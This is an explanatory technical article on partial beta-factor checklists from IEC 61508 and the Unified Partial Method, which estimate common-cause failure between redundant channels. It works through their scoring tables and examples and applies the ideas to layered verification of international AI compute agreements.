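# Partial beta-factor checklists: scoring dependence between verification layers without failure data

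## Verification layers, shared causes and the beta factor

A partial beta-factor checklist is a questionnaire for estimating how often redundant safety equipment will fail together. Engineers install two or more *channels*, such as two pressure sensors that can each shut down a plant, so that one still works when the other has broken. The second channel adds much less protection if the same mistake or flood can disable both. The *beta factor* (β) is the fraction of a channel's failures whose causes also disable the other channel. When engineers have no failure records for measuring β, they answer questions about the channels' separation, design, maintenance and testing, then score the answers and convert the score into a value of β.

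Engineers developed the method for nuclear and process plants, where failure records were scarce. Such records are also lacking in a newer field, the design of checks on whether states and companies keep to agreements about AI computing. Designers there propose using several kinds of check at once, expecting one to catch what another misses. Nobody has measured how often all of them would miss the same violation.

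### Six layers and no failure records

Suppose an agreement requires safety tests on every large AI model before its release. Somebody has to check that the *host*, meaning the state or company whose chips and data centres are under scrutiny, has no untested model running somewhere. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe how such a check could work. The host first makes a *declaration*, its own account of its chips, sites and workloads. The *verifier*, the party that checks compliance, then has four things to establish: that the declared workloads ran as declared, that they obeyed the rules, that the declared chips did no other large-scale work, and that no large clusters of chips are missing from the declaration. A *verification layer* is a set of similar methods that covers all four and could therefore show by itself whether the host complies.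 Baker and colleagues name six:

1. Security features built into the AI chips, which could log a chip's activity and sign statements about the software it is running (*attestation*).
2. Network taps, devices outside the chips that intercept the data passing between them, for comparison with the declared workload.
3. Analog sensors such as power meters. Trusted computers re-run parts of the declared work, and the verifier checks that the declared total fits the physical measurements.
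4. Whistleblower programmes for the host's staff.
5. Interviews with staff.
6. National intelligence activities.

Each layer has a weakness serious enough that a cautious verifier would not rely on it alone. One side may distrust the supplier of the chips. Taps and sensors still have unsolved technical problems, and interviews fail if the people involved can lie without showing it. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined host could get around the first three layers until research on them advances considerably.

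The case for stacking layers is that their miss probabilities multiply. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that, for layered defences in computer security, if each layer misses an attack with probability mᵢ and the layers fail independently, the attack gets past all of them with probability equal to the product of the mᵢ. Six independent layers that each miss one violation in ten would together miss one in a million. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989) defines two events as independent if and only if P(A and B) = P(A) · P(B), so multiplying the probabilities assumes independence. Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent" but do not quantify "largely", and the layers have some things in common, including the host's declaration.

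The beta factor cannot be estimated from experience, because no such verification regime is in force. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for incidents, as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. That is far short of inspecting each other's data centres. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, are still exploring what the two countries could verify, and write that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. On-site inspection is deployable today, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). But the same survey cites Brundage and colleagues as saying that the highest levels of audit assurance, which add hardware attestation and continuous monitoring, are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".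 Even a working regime would build up a record slowly, because a violation that every layer missed would not be logged.

### Root cause, coupling factor and defence

A vessel in a processing plant might have three level transmitters, any one of which can raise the alarm before the vessel overfills. If one technician calibrates all three on the same morning and makes the same error on each, they could all read low, and the vessel could overfill without an alarm. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which two or more channels fail from one shared cause.

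In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, a study of Norwegian oil and gas installations, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) use a calibration case like this one to distinguish a failure's root cause from its coupling factor. The *root cause* is the most basic reason for the failure, the one whose correction would prevent a repeat. Here it is the calibration error. The *coupling factor* is the shared feature that exposes the channels to the same cause. Here, one technician looks after every transmitter on the vessel. A coupling factor doesn't cause a failure by itself. The technician may calibrate all three transmitters correctly for years, but when they do make an error, they repeat it from one transmitter to the next.

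A *defence* is a design or working practice that removes a root cause or breaks a coupling. Training the technician addresses the root cause, while sending a different technician to each transmitter or spreading the work out over time breaks the coupling. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives the example of a plant that services three pumps a month apart and runs a functional test on each pump a month after its service. The test will probably reveal a mistake on the first pump before the crew can repeat it on the third.

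Engineers turn most readily to diversity as a defence, using different equipment for the same job, but it deserves some suspicion. The IAEA's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) warns about diverse components that contain identical parts, although analysts usually treat fully diverse components as safe from common causes. Hauge and colleagues add that when a site has more types of device, technicians get less practice on each and can be expected to make more mistakes.

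Some joint failures do not belong under β. During a fire at one installation in the Norwegian study, several emergency shutdown valves closed too slowly. Investigators found that one hydraulic unit powered them all, and that a recent overhaul had probably left air in the lines. Hauge and colleagues would ideally model that unit as a separate source of failure, and the IAEA likewise advises analysts to model specific dependencies explicitly whenever they can. β then covers only the shared causes that the model does not already include. A signing key used by two verification layers would be far more like the hydraulic unit than like the technician's habits, so it would ideally be modelled separately too.

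### From dangerous failure to miss

Safety engineers care most about *dangerous* failures, which leave equipment unable to act when needed. A shutdown valve that sticks open has failed dangerously, whereas one that closes for no reason has failed safely, though production is lost. A verification layer has to reveal violations when they occur, so the counterpart of a dangerous failure is a *miss*, where the layer fails to reveal a violation that took place. The counterpart of a needless shutdown is a false alarm. A miss most closely matches what engineers call a dangerous *undetected* failure, which no self-test reports and which shows up only at the next inspection or when the equipment has to work. If a network tap goes dead but signals a fault, the failure is detected, because the verifier knows that it can no longer see the traffic.

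The translation from valves to verification layers is imperfect. A valve sticks through wear, dirt or bad maintenance, and engineers describe this with a *failure rate* λ, the expected number of failures per hour. A verification layer can miss a violation even when every device works, because the host chose a *violation route*, one particular way of breaking the agreement, that the layer detects poorly. So a layer has a miss probability p for each route instead of a single rate, and Baker and colleagues point out that a rational host will choose the route least likely to be detected.

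### The beta-factor model

K. N. Fleming introduced the model in 1975, and Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, describe it as still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems. It splits a channel's failure rate in two:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

The first term covers failures that affect only this channel, and the second covers failures of both channels from a common cause. Rausand and Lundteigen, in their lecture slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, also interpret β as the probability that a channel's failure is a common-cause failure, given that the channel has failed.

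The split works equally well for probabilities. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), a study of digital controls in nuclear plants, writes it for a total failure "probability/rate". Take two like layers that each miss a given violation with probability p. Of that p, a share βp comes from causes that blind both layers, and (1 − β)p comes from causes peculiar to one. Both layers miss if a shared cause is at work, which has probability βp, or if each misses for its own reasons, which has probability (1 − β)p multiplied by itself. Adding the two gives

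joint miss ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The sum is approximate because it treats the two possibilities as if they never overlapped, which in the examples below shifts the result by less than 0.0002. With p = 0.10, the formula gives:

| β | Shared causes, βp | Separate causes, ((1 − β)p)² | Joint miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.010 |
| 0.05 | 0.0050 | 0.0090 | 0.014 |
| 0.30 | 0.0300 | 0.0049 | 0.035 |

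A pair of independent layers misses one violation in a hundred, compared with about one in 29 for a pair with β = 0.30. When β is above roughly 0.08, shared causes account for most of the joint misses.

β matters more as the layers get better. With p at 0.10 and β at 0.05, the probability of a joint miss is 1.4 times what it would be if the layers were independent. If p falls to 0.01 and β stays the same, the formula gives 0.00059, nearly six times the 0.0001 expected under independence. The separate term shrinks with the square of p, while the shared term shrinks only in proportion to p, so β limits how much improving each layer separately can reduce joint misses.

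Textbooks print the formula with extra divisors. For two channels that a plant tests every τ hours, Rausand and Lundteigen give the average probability that both have failed when needed as [(1 − β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2. The 3 and the 2 come from averaging over the test interval, during which a hidden fault becomes more likely. The divisors drop out when the miss probability does not change over time.

The model assumes that the channels are alike, with the same failure rate, and that a common cause makes all of them fail. For a pair, the second assumption means only that a shared cause blinds both, but for a larger stack it is severe. With p = 0.10 and β = 0.05, six layers have a joint miss probability of 0.0050, five thousand times the one in a million expected under independence. Three layers already reach 0.0059, so the last three add almost no protection. Rausand and Lundteigen call the second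 assumption potentially over-conservative, since in practice a shared cause often fails only some of the channels. They describe a Norwegian method, PDS, that multiplies the shared term by 0.5 for three channels and by 0.15 for six when any one working channel is enough. Those factors are also based on expert judgement.

Systems with the same pairwise β can differ widely in how many components fail together. Lagos and Ávila tuned six models of simultaneous failure to the same pairwise β and applied them to systems of 30 components. At β = 0.50, the average number of components lost in the first failure ranged from 1.94 to 15.0, depending on the model. Estimating how many layers in a stack of six will fail together therefore requires assumptions beyond the pairwise β values, and those assumptions need their own justification.

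### Layers with different miss probabilities

Whistleblowers and power meters are unlikely to miss a given violation equally often. For channels that differ, Rausand and Lundteigen describe a workaround that replaces the separate failure rates with their geometric mean and leaves the rest of the calculation unchanged. They consider this adequate when the rates are of the same order of magnitude and warn of unrealistic results otherwise.

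The formula can easily give an impossible result. Suppose one layer misses 2% of violations and the other misses 40%. The geometric mean of these rates is 0.089, and with β = 0.30 the formula gives a joint miss rate of 0.031. This is impossible because the better layer's miss rate is only 0.020, and two layers cannot both miss more often than one of them does.

When two layers have different miss probabilities, β depends on which layer's misses it is a fraction of. Write c for the probability that a shared cause blinds both layers, and p₁ and p₂ for their miss probabilities. The joint miss probability is then about c + (p₁ − c)(p₂ − c). With p₁ = 0.02, p₂ = 0.4 and c = 0.006, shared causes make up 30% of the better layer's misses and 1.5% of the weaker layer's. The joint miss probability is 0.0115, against 0.008 under independence. Anyone who quotes a β for unlike layers therefore has to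 state which layer it refers to. Using the better layer keeps the joint miss probability within the possible range. At β = 1 it equals the better layer's own 0.020, so the weaker layer adds nothing.

### Three ways to obtain β

An analyst with good records can calculate what fraction of the dangerous failures of a type of equipment belonged to common-cause events. This requires many records. Hauge and colleagues reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six installations, together with the plants' own staff, to estimate this fraction for a handful of equipment types.

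An analyst without failure records can use a generic beta factor. The IAEA suggests 0.1 as a presumably conservative value for a first screening, and Lagos and Ávila put generic values for well-designed redundant equipment at about 1% to 10%. Using such a value assumes that the new equipment resembles the equipment the value came from. That assumption is somewhat reasonable for pumps in different power stations, but there is no population of network taps and whistleblower programmes from which to derive a generic value.

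The remaining way is to score the defences, as partial beta-factor methods do. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* traces one of them to the question of which attributes of a system reduce common-cause failures. The analyst grades the system on each attribute and combines the grades into an overall β, by addition in some versions and by multiplication in others. The procedure needs no failure history of the system, which is why it appeals to a field that has none. Someone must still decide how much each grade counts. In one of the first such methods, which Humphreys published in 1987, experts set these weights by judgement.

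## How the IEC 61508 scoring table turns answers into a beta factor

The scoring table in IEC 61508 is derived from Humphreys's method. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the standard for safety systems with electrical, electronic or programmable parts, such as the transmitters, logic computers and valves that shut down a plant when its pressure gets too high. The standard grades safety functions on four *safety integrity levels*. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), slides from an industry group, gives the limits for functions that rarely have to act. The average probability of failure on demand must be below 0.1 at level 1, and the limit falls by a factor of ten with each level, to 0.0001 at level 4.

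Engineers calculate this probability to show that a design reaches its level, and β is one of the inputs. The 61508 Association works through an example with three pressure transmitters, where a shutdown needs a signal from any two. Each transmitter has 5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous undetected failures per hour, the plant tests them once a year, and β is 10%. The group's probability of failure on demand is 0.000236. The common-cause term βλτ/2 contributes 0.10 × 5 × 10⁻⁷ × 8,760 / 2 = 0.000219, or 93% of the total, so a percentage error in β causes nearly the same percentage error in the result.

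Annex D in Part 6 of the standard gives a method for choosing β. The current edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), labels the annex "informative", so following it is not required. In the first edition, IEC (2000) explained that the method was needed because many sources suggested a likely range for β but left users to choose a value within it subjectively.

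### The eight groups of questions

The December 1997 draft of Part 6 (IEC, 1997) contains the whole table, with 39 questions in eight groups. The 2000 edition has the same point values in the first four groups. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2024) counts 37 questions in eight groups in the 2010 edition. The two missing questions are probably the pair that gave points for extra channels, because the 2010 edition deals with extra channels separately. Other point values may also have changed, so anyone scoring real equipment needs the 2010 text.

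The draft has one set of points for the *logic subsystem* (the computer or relays that decide whether to shut down) and another for sensors and actuators. The table below gives the points for logic. Each question has two numbers, X and Y, and a "yes" earns their sum.

| Group | Maximum | Examples, with points as X + Y |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | 10 | Channels on separate circuit boards, 3.0 + 1.0; channels in separate cabinets, 2.5 + 0.5 |
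| Diversity and redundancy | 20 | One electronic channel and one relay channel, 7.0 + 0; different maintenance staff at different times, 2.5 + 0; different designers who do not communicate, 1.0 + 1.0 |
| Complexity, design and experience | 10 | Over five years' experience with the same hardware in similar environments, 1.0 + 1.5; at most ten inputs or outputs per channel, 0 + 1.0 |
| Assessment and feedback | 10 | Design reviews that consider common causes, 0 + 3.0; full analysis of all field failures, with feedback into the design, 0.5 + 3.5 |
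| Procedures | 10 | Staggered maintenance, with diagnostic tests between one channel and the next, 1.5 + 0.5; off-site repair of circuit boards and full testing before reinstallation, 0.5 + 1.0 |
| Competence and training | 10 | Designers trained in common-cause failures, 2.0 + 3.0; maintainers trained in them, 0.5 + 4.5 |
| Environmental control | 10 | Limited access for personnel, 0.5 + 2.5; operation within the tested range of temperature, dust and vibration, 3.0 + 1.0 |
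| Environmental testing | 20 | Tests of immunity to all relevant environmental influences, to recognised standards, 10.0 + 10.0 |

When answers exclude each other, such as low, medium and high diagnostic coverage, the maxima include only the highest-scoring one. They add up to 100, as do the maxima for sensors and actuators.

Engineers score the sensors, the logic and the actuators separately because their conditions differ. A logic computer usually sits in a controlled room, while a sensor may be outdoors on exposed pipework. Some of the questions also differ. Two sensors that work on different physical principles, such as pressure and temperature, earn 7.5 points. Different electrical designs or different manufacturers earn 5.5, but the same product sold under two brand names earns no points.

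IEC does not allow users to split a question's points, so a "yes" earns all of them and a "no" earns none. Answers can overlap. For example, channels in separate cabinets are also on separate circuit boards, so they earn the points for both. Several questions ask for documents, such as records of design reviews and training.

Other questions concern future maintenance. A designer cannot know who will maintain a plant in ten years' time, so the IEC tells designers to make reasonable assumptions and then inform the operator which procedures the score depends on. Part of the score is therefore for procedures that the operator has yet to carry out. If the operator later has the same technician maintain both channels, the calculated β does not change until somebody scores the system again.

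IEC also strongly recommends that each group score at least one twentieth of the total. A system with 80 points should have at least 4 in every group, so that a high score in one area does not mask neglect in another. Environmental testing has a single question, worth either 20 points or none, so a system without those tests fails the recommendation whatever its total. The recommendation is advice in a note, and β can be calculated whether or not a system meets it.

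### X, Y and the credit for diagnostic tests

The table has two columns because a shared cause seldom disables every channel at the same moment. In IEC's example, a cooling fan fails and all the channels overheat. They warm at different rates and tolerate different temperatures, so the second channel may fail tens of minutes after the first. Programmable channels can test themselves continually and compare outputs with each other. If a test finds the first failure quickly enough, the system can shut the plant down while another channel still works.

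Fast tests make some defences more valuable. If one channel is electronic and the other uses relays, heat is likely to make them fail at different times, which gives the tests time to detect the first failure before the second. All 7.0 points for this defence are therefore in column X. Training maintainers to understand common-cause failures helps to prevent mistakes, and fast tests add little to that, so 4.5 of the 5.0 points for training are in column Y. IEC divided the points between the columns by engineering judgement.

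A factor Z then says how much the tests increase the X points. It depends on how often the tests run and on their *diagnostic coverage*, the share of faults they detect. The draft gives these values:

| Diagnostic coverage | Logic, under 1 minute | Logic, 1 to 5 minutes | Sensors, under 2 hours | Sensors, 2 hours to 2 days | Sensors, 2 days to 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 99% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
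| At least 90% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| At least 60% | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |

With longer intervals Z is zero. The sensor values also apply to actuators.

Diagnostic tests earn credit only if a detected fault leads to action before the second channel fails. IEC allows three arrangements. The system can shut down automatically when it finds a fault. It can keep running with fewer channels and shut down immediately when only one is left. Or staff can follow a formal procedure that requires them to investigate the fault within the claimed test interval, and then either repair the channel or, if the fault could spread, shut the plant down. IEC notes that process plants are unlikely to be able to shut down in the minutes allowed for logic, and without that shutdown their diagnostic tests do not reduce β for the programmable electronics.

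Network taps and power meters could also report their own faults, but the verifier would need an equivalent of a shutdown, such as requiring the host to stop large workloads until the tap works again. If the host can keep running them while the verifier waits for a repair, the prompt fault report does not protect the second layer.

### From the score to β

The engineer adds up the X points and the Y points for every question with a "yes" and calculates two scores:

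S = X + Y

S_D = X(Z + 1) + Y

S leads to β for failures that the diagnostic tests cannot detect. S_D leads to β_D, the corresponding fraction for failures that they can detect. When Z is zero the scores are equal. The draft converts either score with the same lookup table:

| Equipment | Score below 45 | Score 45 to 70 | Score 70 to 120 | Score of at least 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 5% | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |
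| Sensors and actuators | 10% | 5% | 2% | 1% |

According to a note under the lookup table, its highest β values are lower than engineers would normally use because IEC assumes that they also apply the standard's other techniques against systematic failures. On that assumption, a system that scores zero still gets a β of only 5% or 10%. Someone who used the checklist without the rest of IEC 61508 would not have that reason to expect β to stay below 10%.

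The draft applies the method to four logic systems. Two have diverse channels and two have ordinary redundancy. In each pair, one has good diagnostic tests and the other has poor ones. The diverse systems have 14.5 X points and 3.0 Y points for diversity. One design that would earn exactly this has an electronic and a relay channel, diagnostic tests that use a different technology, and different people for design, commissioning and maintenance. The other two systems have 2.0 and 1.0 points for diversity. For the remaining groups IEC gave every system half of the listed points, a shortcut it rules out in practice. The scores and the lookup table give these results:

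| System | X | Y | Z | S | β | S_D | β_D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse, good tests | 33.5 | 25.5 | 2 | 59 | 2% | 126 | 0.5% |
| Diverse, poor tests | 33.5 | 25.5 | 0 | 59 | 2% | 59 | 2% |
| Redundant, good tests | 21.0 | 23.5 | 2 | 44.5 | 5% | 86.5 | 1% |
| Redundant, poor tests | 21.0 | 23.5 | 0 | 44.5 | 5% | 44.5 | 5% |

For the diverse system with good tests, S is 33.5 + 25.5 = 59, which falls in the 2% band. S_D is 33.5 × 3 + 25.5 = 126, which falls in the 0.5% band.

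The two fractions then go into the total rate of dangerous common-cause failures, which Govardhan Rao and colleagues give as

λ_CC = λ_DU β + λ_DD β_D

where λ_DU is a channel's rate of dangerous undetected failures and λ_DD its rate of dangerous detected ones. Suppose that each channel of the diverse system has 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour and that the tests detect 99% of them. Undetected common-cause failures then occur at a rate of 10⁻⁸ × 0.02 = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, and detected ones at 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.005 = 4.95 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

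The detected failures are about 25 times as frequent, but they do much less harm. If repairs take eight hours and the plant does a full test once a year, a detected failure disables the system for eight hours and an undetected one for half a year on average. Undetected failures then account for about 96% of the probability that a common cause has disabled the system when the plant needs it. Even with excellent diagnostics, most of that probability depends on the 2%, which Z does not reduce.

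A miss by a verification layer corresponds to an undetected failure, so S is the relevant score. S cannot reach the best band, which starts at 120 points. With the draft's points, a logic subsystem scores only 112.5 even if every answer is "yes", including answers to questions that exclude each other. Reaching 120 requires a Z above zero. The lowest β that the draft can give for undetected failures is therefore 1% for logic and 2% for sensors and actuators.

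For machinery, IEC (2021) publishes a related standard, IEC 62061, which has a simplified checklist of its own.

### What the points reward

In the draft, two logic channels from different designers who did not communicate earn 2 points, while environmental testing earns 20. For sensors and actuators, the question about designers carries no points.

In the worked example, if the diverse system with good tests loses its points for different designers, S_D falls from 126 to 122 and β_D stays at 0.5%. If it instead loses the 10 points that the example assumes for environmental testing, S_D falls to 106 and β_D doubles to 1%.

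The table gives few points for using different people. For a logic subsystem, different designers earn 2 points, separate test methods and people during commissioning earn 1.5, and different maintainers at different times earn 2.5. These total 6 points out of 100, compared with 5 for training the maintainers.

Three of the sensor questions directly address the case where one technician miscalibrates the level transmitters on the same morning. Sending different people at different times earns 2.5 points, staggering the maintenance earns 3, and training the maintainers earns 5. A plant with none of these defences could still score 89.5 out of 100, which gives a β of 2%, even though nothing would stop the calibration error from affecting all its transmitters.

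The weights are easier to defend for the equipment IEC had in mind, because heat, vibration and electromagnetic interference reach every channel in a cabinet, and laboratories have recognised tests for them. For two verification layers, designers and vendors matter far more than humidity. A checklist that gives environmental testing ten times the weight of independent design would mostly measure something irrelevant to those layers.

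### Engineering judgement in place of data

The IEC 61508 annex states that there is "no known data" on hardware-related common-cause failures for calibrating the method, and that its tables therefore rest on engineering judgement. The 1997 draft says the same. The judgement covers the points for each defence, their division between X and Y, and the values of β in the lookup table.

Govardhan Rao and colleagues object that the annex gives no basis for the value of each question, so nobody can add a question and know how many points it deserves. They therefore propose a different scoring method. Their objection also applies to the existing questions. A reader cannot tell whether using different designers earns 2 points because experts thought the defence weak, because they thought it rare, or because 2 points were left over from a total of 100.

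IEC also argues that older failure records could not fill the gap. It says β values from historical data are likely to be invalid for programmable systems, because these systems can include defences that make them less susceptible to common causes than other technologies. None of the existing models it had examined allowed for automatic cross-checks between channels. Diagnostic tests may also catch the first failure before the cause reaches the second channel, and staff may then never recognise or report it as a common-cause failure. This is a fair reason not to copy an old β, but it doesn't support the particular numbers in the table, and it implies that evidence for correcting them will also be hard to collect.

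The first edition calculates the rate of common-cause failures by multiplying β by the rate of random hardware failures. This assumes that the two kinds of failure are linked. IEC calls the justification for a direct link "tenuous" but says the correlation does occur in practice, and it offers two likely explanations. Equipment that frequently breaks needs more repairs, and each repair is another chance for a technician to introduce the same fault in every channel. Complicated equipment has more parts that can break and is also harder to understand and test. Neither explanation easily applies to a miss that occurs while every device is working.

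The other assumption is that the causes lie in hardware. IEC excludes software because a calculation from hardware failure rates cannot account for software's complexity, and IEC considers systematic failures impractical to model. Other parts of the standard are meant to keep software faults acceptably rare. The annex explicitly warns against taking its result as covering software. This leaves out a large part of the problem for compute verification, because attestation depends on software and signing keys, and layers also compare their observations with a declaration.

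Many engineers seem to skip the questions. The 61508 Association reports that it typically sees the most conservative β values used without proper evaluation. Govardhan Rao (2026), in *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, writes that the checklist itself often produces conservative estimates, which can lead to unnecessary safety measures and added cost. She also finds that it reflects the technology available when the IEC wrote it.

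### Voting arrangements and the third edition

The first edition gives the same β for any number of channels, because IEC kept the beta-factor model's assumption that a shared cause disables every channel.

The 2010 edition adds a correction for the *voting arrangement*, the number of channels that must respond before the system acts. "1oo2" means one out of two, and "2oo3" means two out of three. The scoring table now gives β for a 1oo2 system, and a further table gives multipliers for larger groups. The 61508 Association shows a multiplier of 1.5 for 2oo3. The increase makes sense because a 2oo3 group fails when any two channels fail, and it has three possible pairs, while a 1oo2 group has only one.

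For the Association's three pressure transmitters, β rises from 10% to 15%, and their probability of failure on demand rises from 0.000236 to 0.000344. The β for the logic computer's input modules, which also vote 2oo3, rises from 2% to 3%. The probability for the whole safety function, including the valves, rises from 0.00129 to 0.00140. This increase is modest because the two valves, which vote 1oo2 and keep their β of 10%, contribute most of the total.

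A verification regime also has a voting arrangement. If the verifier acts when any one layer raises an alarm, a violation escapes only when every layer misses it. A verifier worried about false accusations may wait until two layers raise an alarm. With three layers, a shared cause that makes any two of them miss the violation is then enough to hide it. For the same β between each pair, the regime is more likely to miss a violation when it requires two alarms.

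Voting on the third edition of Part 6 closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC 2026), and The 61508 Association expects the new edition of the standard in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The new Part 6 adds methods for estimating β between devices on one circuit board and within complex semiconductors. Another new annex explains how to estimate failure rates, with confidence intervals, from field experience.

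The March 2025 committee draft (IEC, 2025) keeps the scoring method in a revised form. Annex D is still informative, sensors and logic now have separate scoring tables, and the table for larger groups of channels remains. Detected and undetected failures still have their own β values, but the list of tables no longer includes one for Z, so the credit for diagnostic tests may work differently. The draft of Part 2, which contains requirements, adds an annex on common-cause failure analysis that a summary of IEC (2025) lists as normative. Some analysis of common causes may therefore become compulsory while the scoring table stays optional.

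The new edition is no better suited to an opponent who looks for weak points. IEC says the edition sets no requirements for malevolent action outside the hazard and risk analysis phase, and that it refers readers to separate security standards. The checklist uses answers about cables, cabinets and training to estimate how often accidents and mistakes will disable two channels together, but a host that wants to hide a workload can study the same answers to find a shared weakness to exploit.

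## How the Unified Partial Method scores a system

British nuclear engineers score redundant equipment with a different checklist, the Unified Partial Method (UPM). It has the same ancestor as the IEC table and also has eight headings, but the analyst grades the system under each heading, or *subfactor*, from A (worst) to E (best) instead of answering yes-or-no questions. Every grade has a fixed score. The analyst adds the eight scores and divides by a constant to get β, which can be as high as 30%, three times the highest value in the IEC table.

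### From Humphreys to Brand and Gabbott

In the 1980s engineers tried two ways of calculating β from judgements about defences, one of which was to multiply scores. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) describes a method in which the analyst gives each of 19 defences a value between 0 and 1, with 0 for strong protection, and β is the product of all 19. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues object that one strong defence can make β low even when the other 18 are weak. For example, if 18 defences get 0.99 and the last gets 0.1, β is 0.083.

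Humphreys added the scores instead. Reliability engineers weighted eight features of a system by importance, and Humphreys set the scores so that the highest and lowest possible β agreed with published values for dependent failures. The company Rolls-Royce and Associates had described a model with eight such features in 1986, a year before Humphreys's paper. Zitrou's *Exploring a Bayesian Approach for Structural Modelling of Common Cause Failures* (2006) traces the structure of UPM to the Rolls-Royce model and the weights in UPM to Humphreys's discussions with engineers, so the Rolls-Royce model and Humphreys's were probably versions of one method.

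Brand and Gabbott developed UPM from this model at the consultancy AEA Technology in 1993, and Brand revised it in 1996. A different family tree appears in a review of 20 beta-factor models by Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2023), *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models*, which derives UPM from the method with 19 defences. Zitrou's account fits better, because UPM adds its scores and its eight subfactors match the Rolls-Royce headings closely:

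| UPM subfactor | Rolls-Royce heading | What the analyst grades |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy and diversity | Similarity | How many channels there are and how much they differ; simple one-out-of-two redundancy gets an A |
| Separation | Separation | How far the channels are kept apart |
| Understanding | Complexity | How well designers, operators and analysts understand the system, given its complexity and their experience with it |
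| Analysis | Analysis | How thoroughly engineers have studied dependent failures in the design; an A means no formal safety assessment and no knowledge of the problem |
| Operator interaction | Procedures | The quality of written procedures and how much staff interact with the system |
| Safety culture | Training | Training and attitudes; a D requires simulator training, dedicated staff and systematic practice for emergencies |
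| Environmental control | Control | Control of the conditions around the equipment |
| Environmental tests | Tests | Testing of the equipment against those conditions |

The analyst first draws the physical boundary of the system and records the data and time available. For each subfactor, they then compare the system with a table of criteria, choose a grade and write down the reason. Zitrou counts the fact that other engineers can review this record among the method's advantages. According to Rowlands and El-Shanawany's *UK Experience of Developing Alpha Factors for Use in Nuclear PRA Models* (2014), the analyst has to understand the system but need not be an expert on it.

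### Why each grade is worth about a quarter of the one below

Shorthill and colleagues recalculated Humphreys's scores from the original derivation. Their values differ slightly from the published ones:

| Subfactor | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy and diversity | 1,800 | 433 | 104 | 25 | 6 |
| Separation | 2,400 | 577 | 139 | 33 | 8 |
| Understanding | 1,800 | 433 | 104 | 25 | 6 |
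| Analysis | 1,800 | 433 | 104 | 25 | 6 |
| Operator interaction | 3,000 | 721 | 173 | 42 | 10 |
| Safety culture | 1,500 | 360 | 87 | 21 | 5 |
| Environmental control | 1,800 | 433 | 104 | 25 | 6 |
| Environmental tests | 1,200 | 288 | 69 | 17 | 4 |
| Sum | 15,300 | 3,678 | 884 | 213 | 51 |

Redundancy and diversity also has two intermediate grades, A+ at 882 and B+ at 212. If s_k is the score for the grade on subfactor k, then

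β = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₈) / d

where d is 51,000 in the recalculated version. A system with an A on everything gets 15,300 / 51,000 = 0.30. One with an E on everything gets 51 / 51,000 = 0.001. The version of UPM that Zitrou describes has d = 50,000 and runs from 0.00102 to 0.302. Hauge and colleagues give the lower limit of Humphreys's method as 0.01%, but the scores themselves give 0.1%.

The spacing of the scores follows from these two limits. The highest β is 300 times the lowest, and four steps separate A from E. If every step divides the score by the same number, that number is the fourth root of 300, or about 4.16. The table uses this ratio throughout (1,800 / 433, 433 / 104 and so on). The intermediate grades are half a step down, at a ratio of about 2.04.

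Zitrou's reason for using equal ratios is that a system's defences become gradually harder to improve. Raising redundancy and diversity from A to B lowers β by 0.027, while raising it from D to E lowers β by less than 0.0004. It seems plausible that the first precautions do the most good, but the particular ratio depends on the number of grades chosen. With six grades and the same limits, each step would divide the score by only 3.1, even with no new evidence about the equipment.

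Humphreys took the limits on β from the literature. A β of 0.05 therefore places a system within a range that specialists already believed in, and grading the system cannot show whether that range is wrong.

### A worked example

Zitrou grades a system of three identical components, two of which must work. She uses scores close to the originals, with d = 50,000:

| Subfactor | Grade | Score | Share of β |
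|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy and diversity | A | 1,750 | 68% |
| Separation | B | 580 | 23% |
| Understanding | D | 25 | 1% |
| Analysis | D | 25 | 1% |
| Operator interaction | D | 40 | 2% |
| Safety culture | D | 20 | 1% |
| Environmental control | C | 100 | 4% |
| Environmental tests | D | 15 | 1% |
| Sum | | 2,555 | |

The sum gives β = 2,555 / 50,000 = 0.051. The redundancy and diversity subfactor accounts for more than two thirds of this value, and together with separation it accounts for 91%. The other six subfactors contribute less than 0.005 in total.

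The recalculated scores put the same grades at 2,611 / 51,000, which also rounds to 0.051. Changing some of the grades then has these effects:

| Change | Sum | β |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2,611 | 0.051 |
| Redundancy and diversity from A to B | 1,244 | 0.024 |
| Separation from B to C | 2,173 | 0.043 |
| All six other subfactors to E | 2,414 | 0.047 |
| Safety culture from D to A | 4,090 | 0.080 |
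| Operator interaction from D to A | 5,569 | 0.109 |

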